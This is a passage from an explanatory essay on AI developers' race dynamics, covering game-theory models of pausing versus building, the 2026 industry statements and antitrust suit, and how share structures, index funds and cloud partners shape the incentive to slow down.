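If the risk is below about 12%, developers would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a contest, because of discounting and the hazard they ignore. AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk, 5% or 10%, is below that level. Gan thinks the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates, because they include futures with slower progress. Still, developers who put the danger at about 10% could be moving this fast mainly because waiting costs them money and other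 people would bear most of the harm.

If the period of rapid progress would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes developers settle on half of their computing power. If κ stays at 7.5%, they go as fast as the model allows. Gan cites forecasts with median lengths of 9 to 18 months, so a period this short could easily happen.

All of these results also depend on safety researchers using the extra time well. A slower pace keeps dangerous systems in use for longer before the period ends, and lowers the risk only if researchers learn enough to make up for that. If they learned nothing, delay would add to the danger, and developers would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule.

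## When the developers' stake does slow them down

A developer that is certain its rival will go ahead may gain nothing from holding back, however much both would lose in a catastrophe. But the rival has just as much to lose, and may be going ahead only because it expects the developer to do the same. If each can see and respond to what the other is doing, fear of a shared catastrophe can slow both down, and how much they have to lose then matters a great deal.

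### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the risk of catastrophe, though people who think racing is unavoidable often describe it as one.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each build or pause. Each developer gets 10 if it wins, −10 if its rival wins, and −90 if there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each gets 0. If both build, they are equally likely to win. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer that builds alone gets 95% × 10 − 5% × 90 = 5 on average. The tables give A's average payoff first and then B's.

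At a 5% risk:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

At a 20% risk:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

At 5%, A should build whether or not B does, because building gets A 5 rather than 0 if B doesn't build, and −4.5 rather than −14 if B does. B reasons the same way, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −4.5, although each would get 0 if neither built.

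At 20%, A still does better by building if B builds, but it does better by pausing if B pauses, because building alone now loses 10 on average. The race has become a coordination problem, or stag hunt.

Developers may also disagree about the risk. If developer A puts it at 5% and developer B at 20%, A builds regardless of what B does. B would much prefer that both pause, but it builds too because it expects A to build. The less worried developer can therefore start a race that the other would have avoided.

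### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three researchers then at OpenAI, gives a general condition for cooperating. Let *t* be the probability that the rival cooperates. A developer gets *w* if both cooperate, *x* if it cooperates alone, *y* if only the rival cooperates and *z* if neither does. It should cooperate if

*tw* + (1 − *t*)*x* > *ty* + (1 − *t*)*z*

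In a coordination problem, this means that *t* has to be above

(*z* − *x*) / [(*z* − *x*) + (*w* − *y*)]

At the 20% risk, the developer will pause only if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will pause too. At the 5% risk, it won't pause even if it is certain that its rival will.

The paper derives five conditions that favor cooperation. One is high trust (a high *t*). The other four change the payoffs, and therefore how much trust is needed. The table shows what happens in the 20% example if each payoff changes by 4.

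| Condition | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% |
| Shared upside | Pausing together is worth 4 more | 36% |
| Low advantage | Building while the rival pauses is worth 4 less | 36% |
| Low exposure | Pausing while the rival builds costs 4 less | 29% |
| Shared downside | Building together costs 4 more | 29% |

A worse catastrophe lowers *x*, *y* and *z* equally, because somebody builds in all three cases. That widens the gap between *w* and *y* but doesn't change the gap between *z* and *x*. If each developer lost 180 instead of 90 in a catastrophe, the trust needed would fall from 44% to 22%.

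Dealing with the same rival repeatedly also makes a developer more willing to pause when the rival does, since continuing to build could bring retaliation and pausing could lead to future cooperation. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore resemble a stag hunt. According to the paper, however, very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single encounter, with no time to retaliate.

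### Letting safety catch up

In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up with AI's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

Each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to full at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster can't happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means staying at the threshold as it rises.

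A firm's profit grows at the rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at the rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it is under the true hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
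| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below it, the firms would race even if they trusted each other completely. Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the rival isn't yet advanced enough to be dangerous.

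For example, suppose a year of development at full speed multiplies a firm's own profit by about 2.7 and divides its rival's by about 2.5, so that α is 1 and β is 0.9. If safety research advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 50% a year. The range between them is wide because each firm gains mostly at the other's expense.

In that range, the two firms can keep each other to the slower pace by threatening to race. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever. Misjudging the rival doesn't have to cost much, though. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

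These cutoffs include only lost profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to society. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the extra harm grows in step with profits, a founder who counts extra harm worth *k* times their own shares has a cutoff 1 + *k* times smaller. For example, a founder who has $20 billion in shares and values each stranger's life at just $10 would count an extra $80 billion of harm from extinction. That makes *k* equal to 4, so two such founders could sustain pacing at a hazard of 1% a year instead of 5%.

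Pacing also has to begin early enough. A leader whose AI systems are far above the threshold keeps racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while its existing systems stayed just as dangerous until safety research caught up. Once developers have gone that far, greater fear of disaster won't necessarily slow them down. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but its speed is fixed in the model, so a firm can't make its systems safer by spending more on that research.

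### What a rival can hide

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival can't immediately see how advanced those models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can use the lag to build a lead in secret, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

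The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which two firms can still sustain pacing, assuming the growth rates above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15% a year.

| Hazard, per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 7% | 5 months |
| 10% | 11½ months |
| 20% | 2½ years |

A higher hazard makes cheating less attractive because the cheater is in danger too. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

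The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track their internal progress. Anthropic's decision to give evaluators access similar to an employee's could therefore make a joint slowdown easier, although the access does not itself slow development. To shorten the lag, evaluators would have to tell rivals something about how advanced a developer's internal models are, which the developer may be reluctant to allow.

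Fear of disaster can also stop development completely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that advance at a constant speed until they choose to stop for good. In their model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it isn't, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has built. If the danger is high enough relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

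Two firms that see each other's decisions immediately, and know each other to be rational, will stop at a definite point. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 1% if its rival made no progress. The firm would want to stop once that month carried more than a 1% chance of disaster. At that point either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms, so getting five developers to stop may be easier than one would expect from treating their decisions as independent, since each one that stops gives the others a reason to follow.

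Developers would still stop much later than the public would want. For a company, a 1% increase in future profits can be worth a 1% chance of losing them all, but hardly anyone outside the company would accept a 1% chance of extinction to raise its profits by 1%.

The outcome is worse if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. Each would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, so they enter a war of attrition. If detection is fairly quick, they eventually stop, and under certain conditions their average overshoot is at most a fixed multiple of the average detection delay. If detection is very slow, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

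Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival would never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With a moderate amount, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring can do harm in this middle range, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out instead of stopping first. Only much faster detection makes an immediate stop stable again.

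### Why these results differ

Three assumptions explain why the size of the disaster matters in these models but not in the two-developer race to deploy first.

| | Race to deploy first | Race with changing speeds | Race with a final stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm respond to its rival? | No, it treats the rival's deployment as certain | Yes, at any moment | Yes, by stopping |
| What can it see? | Nothing that would change its choice | The rival's progress, possibly after a lag | The rival's stop, possibly after a delay |
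| What does waiting preserve? | Nothing, because the rival brings the same danger | Existing profits, while safety catches up | Existing profits, and no further danger if both stop |

Today's competition is in some ways closer to the cases in the second and third columns. Developers release models every few months, watch each other's releases and earn large revenues from their existing models, but they know much less about each other's unreleased models. If two developers are level, a delay by one reduces the danger only if the other responds to it.

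The first column could become more accurate later if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a few weeks' lead became permanent, because a developer might then have no chance to respond to a rival that broke an agreement. The developers' stake in avoiding catastrophe is therefore most likely to slow them before that point.

### A race in the laboratory

There is a little evidence on how people behave in a race like this. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more.

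A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player further ahead won 100 units, and the two players split the prize if they tied. But anyone who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

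Raising the maximum from 60% to 90%, the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, made no detectable difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. People did choose unsafe development less often at 60% and 90% than at 10%, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the discussion and the signs of the regression estimates agree on this one.)

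The rules may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. Over nine rounds, a single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always played safe, and that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. If the rival had chosen unsafe development, a participant's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

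The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded participants' first-round choices from the analysis. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, being further behind was associated with lower estimated odds of an unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

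The experiment doesn't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows people down, because only winners and tied players risked a setback. It does support the assumption that people respond to their rivals. A joint slowdown depends on that response, but the same response can also spread unsafe behavior.

### What developers did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described their situation as a coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't.

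In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on slowing down, which referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On September 12, Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement the same day.

Developers give up little by making such statements. At the 20% risk in the example above, a developer that secretly intends to build loses 10 on average if its rival pauses and 18 if its rival builds. It would therefore want its rival to believe in a joint pause whether or not it intends to pause itself. A developer that sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma and expects that its rivals will never all slow down could also safely promise to slow down if they did.

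The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in the autumn are better evidence, although both companies also had commercial reasons to fix models that were hard to control. A rival slowing down in response would be a clearer sign of coordination, but outsiders might not notice because training is largely hidden.

An explicit agreement to slow down faces a legal obstacle. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they argue the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also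 don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

Subscribers might well gain from the slowdown the lawsuit opposes. If it made a $20 monthly subscription 10% less valuable, a subscriber would lose $24 a year. Valuing a life at $10 million, that loss would be worth accepting if the slowdown lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.00024 percentage points. An agreement among all the developers would give every subscriber the full reduction in risk, whereas a customer who switches products alone gets almost none of it.

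*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* distinguishes a race to cut corners on safety, which can leave both companies and the public worse off, from a price war, which hurts companies but mostly helps their customers. Antitrust law exists to protect price competition, but companies could use an agreement on safety to avoid price wars too.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

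The US government has so far left most of the work on AI safety to the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

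The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could still make a later slowdown easier if they revealed how advanced each company's unreleased models were, but not if they only checked whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

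In other industries, voluntary rules seem to work better when a regulator backs them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares the American nuclear industry's inspection program with Responsible Care, a program run by chemical companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear program more successful, possibly because a federal regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. Trump's board could do the same for AI if it had those powers, but it would also need an agreed pace to enforce.

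## Whether outside shareholders weaken or strengthen the developers' stake

Anthropic's share sale gave the company a huge number of new owners, most of whom will never hear about an individual safety decision. Someone with $15,000 of its stock in a retirement account owns about a hundred-millionth of the company. They might hate profiting from a risk to strangers, but nothing they do with the shares would noticeably change that risk. As founders sell and the public buys, a developer could end up with millions of decent owners, none of whom feels responsible for the risk.

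How much outside shareholders matter depends on who makes the decisions. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote. Companies can separate the two, and the leading AI developers have mostly done so.

### Who controls Anthropic

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic has five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share. The founders' joint company holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, leaving at most 49.9% for all Class A shares combined. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders' pressure.

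Founders can give away 98% of their own shares and keep their say over the Class F share. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, so outsiders could settle a question that divided the founders. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects a majority of the directors. It does this through another special share, which also has no claim on profits. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks they look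 like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

| | Claim on Anthropic's profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | About 13% | 50.1% of the votes on most matters, plus the votes of their own Class A shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of directors |
| Amazon and Google | 28% | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| Other shareholders | About 59% | Less than 49.9% of the votes |

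It is hard to tell how secure the trust's power is. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the blogger loops (2026), says that the trustees choose their own successors but that the agreement governing them isn't public. Loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a lot of money in the company and the trustees have none, so the people who could remove this check are among those who might lose the most money because of it.

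Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so about a third of the seats will be up for election each year. This would slow any attempt to take over the company by replacing its board.

### Control at the other developers

Extra votes for founders have become common. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

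The figures below for Anthropic's competitors are from 2025 or earlier, and new share issues will have changed some of them. Musk's figures are from before SpaceX merged with xAI and went public in 2026.

| Developer | Who has control | Their claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects most directors, and the founders have 50.1% of other votes | Trust none, founders about 13% |
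| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them | About 26% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with about 79% of the votes | About 42% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | About 6% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | About 13% |

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rule. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023 also shows that a formal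 power can have little effect in practice.

Alphabet and Meta have no comparable legal mission. Their founders can ignore outside investors, whether those investors want more profit or more caution. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to end Zuckerberg's extra votes, but the proposals failed because he voted against them. Zuckerberg has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover, so his control protects the public from catastrophe only if he is right about that.

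### What founders do with other people's money

The size of a founder's stake doesn't affect a purely financial decision, because it scales the gains and losses equally. But founders with a smaller stake give up less money when they act on anything else they care about.

An Anthropic founder who gives away all but 2% of their original shares will own about 0.026% of the company. If this founder would personally give up $1 million for a safer model, they could approve almost $4 billion of company spending on it, compared with about $77 million before giving the shares away. For the precaution that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the founder's own financial gain from skipping it falls from $20 million to about $400,000, which leaves them much less financial reason to act against their conscience.

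When founders control a company but own little of it, the company follows their motives more closely, including vanity. A founder who would pay $1 million of their own money for the glory of building the first superhuman AI could let the company lose almost $4 billion in a reckless attempt to build it. This control helps the public if the founders care more about strangers than an ordinary investor would and are not unusually keen to win.

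The trustees lack even the indirect financial motive of a founder who has promised shares to charity. They could approve any amount of safety spending without losing money, but their formal power is to choose directors, which is an imprecise way to influence a release date.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a company can come to do things that most of its owners would reject. They assume that people care about harm to others only when they feel responsible for it.

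In their example, a company can make $100 without harming anyone, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to others. The harmless option is better for society, because it yields $100 while the other yields $90 after subtracting the damage. Shareholders who had to vote would choose the harmless option if they gave a dollar of damage to others more than 5/6 of the weight they gave a dollar of their own profit, because 5/6 of $60 is the $50 of profit they would give up.

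Suppose the company is clean, and a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy it at a valuation of $120. If the bid succeeds, anyone who refused has to sell at a lower valuation, say $110. If it fails, anyone who accepted is still paid at the $120 valuation and can buy the shares back at $100. A small shareholder therefore does better by accepting either way. One small holding almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so the shareholder hardly feels responsible for it and sells. Everyone else does the same. The bidder then switches the company to the dirty technology and makes $30, even if every former owner would have voted against the change.

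Nobody has the same reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. An altruist who paid $150 for one would end up with a company worth $100. Ownership therefore moves companies from clean to dirty, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". The argument depends on shareholders judging an action by its consequences. As ProMarket observes, someone who follows Kant and asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way would reason differently.

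American law has made this kind of takeover much harder. Bidders can no longer easily pay holdouts a lower price, and most companies can adopt a "poison pill", a defense that in practice forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

While the Class F share exists, nobody can take over Anthropic this way, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the votes. The company has adopted some version of most of the defenses that Hart and Zingales list for founders who want a clean company: extra votes, a mission in the charter, staggered terms, and like-minded people who choose their successors. The economists are skeptical of some of these. A mission is difficult to enforce because courts rarely overrule directors who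 claim to be serving the company, and an entrenched board is hard to remove even if it is incompetent.

### Voting, selling and boycotting

Small shareholders seem much more likely to make a company consider harm to others if they can vote on its decisions. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) show that majority votes lead to the socially best choice if most investors care even slightly about others and own a little of many companies, because each voter gives up very little while the vote affects everyone.

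For example, in 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned a toxic chemical for $19 million, but instead put it into the Ohio River, where it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have wanted to burn it if they gave a dollar of harm to others a little over 1/100 of the weight they gave a dollar of their own, though there is no evidence that anyone asked them about it. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned it.

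The same sums work for the AI gamble described earlier, where a developer skips testing, gains $34.5 billion on average for its owners and imposes $85 billion of expected harm on everyone else. If an owner holds the fraction *f* of the company and gives others the weight *a*, that owner should vote against the gamble when

*a* × [85 − (1 − *f*) × 34.5] > *f* × 34.5

The square brackets contain the harm to victims minus the profit that the other owners would lose.

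| Owner | Fraction of the company | Cost of refusing the gamble | Weight on others needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with $15,000 of shares | 1 in 100 million | $345 | 1 in 146 million |
| Anthropic founder | 1.3% | $450 million | 1 in 114 |
| Sole owner | 100% | $34.5 billion | 2 in 5 |

By this measure, spreading ownership among the public makes a developer's owners far more willing to refuse a dangerous profit, as long as those owners make the decision. Large owners are supposed to be good at keeping managers efficient, and for the same reason they may put too much weight on profit.

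The result depends on how much of the harm shareholders feel responsible for. In their 2017 article, Hart and Zingales assumed that each shareholder feels responsible only for a share of the harm proportional to their holding. In that case the investor with $15,000 counts $850 of harm against $345 of profit, and all three owners in the table need the same weight, about 2 in 5. The later paper instead assumes that each voter counts the whole harm. Real people are probably somewhere in between. Some shareholders may treat the tiny effect of their vote as zero, as many consumers do with their purchases.

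Voting avoids the free-rider problem that makes customers' demand for safety so weak. A shareholder who votes for safety pays for it only if the majority agrees, and then all the other shareholders pay too, much as with a tax.

Selling shares in a dangerous company does little to change it, because less scrupulous investors buy them at a slight discount. Broccardo and colleagues find that if even the most caring investors wouldn't bear most of the cost of a cleanup alone, the only equilibrium is for nobody to sell and no company to change. They find that customer boycotts fail in the same way. Consistent with their result on selling, divestment from apartheid South Africa had no measurable effect on South African companies' share prices. Boycotts have a better record than the theory suggests. In one older survey, 24 of 90 were at least partly successful, but they seem to work mainly by damaging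 a company's reputation in the media.

If most investors don't care about others, voting achieves nothing and a determined minority does better by leaving. Publicly selling or boycotting is also better than voting at changing people's minds, because newspapers can report each famous person who joins.

Someone also has to put the question on the ballot. If that costs $1 million, an investor would have to place a weight of about 1 in 300 on others to pay for it in the DuPont case, and about 1 in 50,000 in the AI gamble. Funds that promise to raise such issues can collect the money from many investors.

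A harder problem for AI is that managers know much more about the risk than shareholders do. Developers also launch new models every few months, so shareholders who meet once a year can't vote on each release. They could more plausibly vote on a standing rule, such as whether to give outside evaluators permanent access. If only one developer's shareholders vote for caution, a competitor may take its customers and do the damage instead. Hart and Zingales raise this difficulty without resolving it.

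### Investors who own the whole market

Many investors own shares in all the competitors. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected most institutional investors to hold the big AI companies in roughly this way. People in finance call an investor who owns a slice of the entire market a "universal owner."

A universal owner, meaning an investor with shares across the whole market, would lose much more in a catastrophe than its stake in one developer. The world's listed companies are worth very roughly $150 trillion, about 100 times Anthropic's value at its public offering. If extinction would destroy all of that value, a precaution that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $150 billion to universal owners as a group. Shareholders who considered only their Anthropic shares would value it at $1.5 billion.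 Even without any concern for strangers, the share of the harm that shareholders take into account rises from 0.002% to about 0.2%, which is still tiny.

Universal owners should also care much less about which developer wins the race. If Anthropic delays a model and its customers go to Google, these owners lose on one holding and gain on the other. In Gan's model of three racing developers, a single owner of all three would in effect choose the common rule, which removes most of the risk. The drawback, which Hart and Zingales mention, is that companies with the same owners may also stop competing on price. They could do so without any agreement, so there would be little to prosecute under antitrust law.

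The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that humanity survives. The coronavirus pandemic killed millions of people, yet world share prices, which fell by about a third in early 2020, ended the year higher than they started it. Investors who cared only about their portfolios suffered no lasting loss, so the value of a portfolio can be a very poor measure of human harm.

Universal owners also have more to gain from AI, because they own the companies that use it. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer 1% of its value, or $15 billion. If that is the only cost, universal owners should accept the delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, whereas people who own only the developer need a cut of a full percentage point. But if the delay also postpones productivity gains worth 0.1% of the whole market, it costs universal owners another $150 billion, and the cut they need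 rises to 0.11 points. Universal owners who expect AI to transform the economy could be nearly as impatient as the developers.

### What index funds did about carbon

Climate change is the closest test of this theory, since universal owners bear some of the damage that an oil or power company does to the rest of the economy. In a 2021 article, José Azar, Miguel Duro, Igor Kadach and Gaizka Ormazabal studied BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers. These managers had contacted heavy emitters more often than other companies, and companies in which they held larger stakes later emitted less. The association became stronger as the managers made public commitments on the environment. The managers may not have caused the reductions, because they could have concentrated on companies that were going to cut emissions anyway.

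That year a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board with the support of large index fund managers. ExxonMobil has increased its oil production since then.

BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2021 but only about 4% in 2024. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued all three managers, accusing them of using their holdings in competing coal companies to reduce output. An index manager that tried to slow every AI developer at once could expect a similar lawsuit.

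Fund managers also keep very little of what they save their clients. Suppose a manager handles 5% of the world's shares for an annual fee of 0.05%. The precaution worth $150 billion to universal owners would be worth $7.5 billion to the manager's clients, but would protect only about $4 million a year in fees. The manager could easily lose more than that if one large client objected to its politics and left.

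The votes that changed Exxon's board could not have changed the boards of Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders. Index funds also can't threaten to sell, because they have to hold whatever is in the index. Their votes can affect the outcome at some of the companies that supply and finance AI developers, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, where no founder has a controlling block. If universal owners ever put pressure on developers, they may have to do it through these companies.

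### Amazon and Google

Anthropic's two largest outside owners are Amazon, which held 14.6% of the company after the public offering, and Google, which held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on November 20 these stakes were worth about $316 billion, more than twice the seven founders' combined holdings. Amazon could raise its share to 23.6% by converting all its notes into stock, but neither company can vote on ordinary matters.

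Google and Amazon would lose a great deal if Anthropic caused a catastrophe, since their own businesses would suffer along with their shares in Anthropic. But they also earn money from Anthropic in ways that depend on its growth. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. That averages about $28 billion a year, or about 40% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A slowdown wouldn't reduce these bills, so Anthropic is under pressure to keep selling even if no shareholder asks it to.

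Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. By Lichtenberg's account, these resales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three companies also offer competing models, so if Claude became more cautious and refused more requests, they could direct customers to another model on the same page.

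Google's stake in Anthropic should make it slightly less eager to beat Anthropic. In the winner-takes-all race between two developers described earlier, a developer with no stake in its rival rushes to deploy once success is worth more than 2. Google would get 13.4% of Anthropic's winnings if it lost, which raises its threshold to about 2.3. Anthropic's threshold stays at 2 because it owns no part of Google. Google would still gain much more by winning, since it would keep all of its own winnings.

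Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners could learn things about its operations that would help them compete. That knowledge could also make a joint slowdown easier to trust, since a company that rents out chips may notice if a customer suddenly starts a much larger training run. Google would learn more about Anthropic this way than Anthropic would about Google.

These companies could still have influence in a crisis without a vote. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire Altman and his staff helped reverse his firing within days. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. If Anthropic's trustees appointed directors who wanted to hold back a model for a year, the company would still need chips from Amazon and Google, which might prefer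 to rent them to a developer that planned to release its models sooner.
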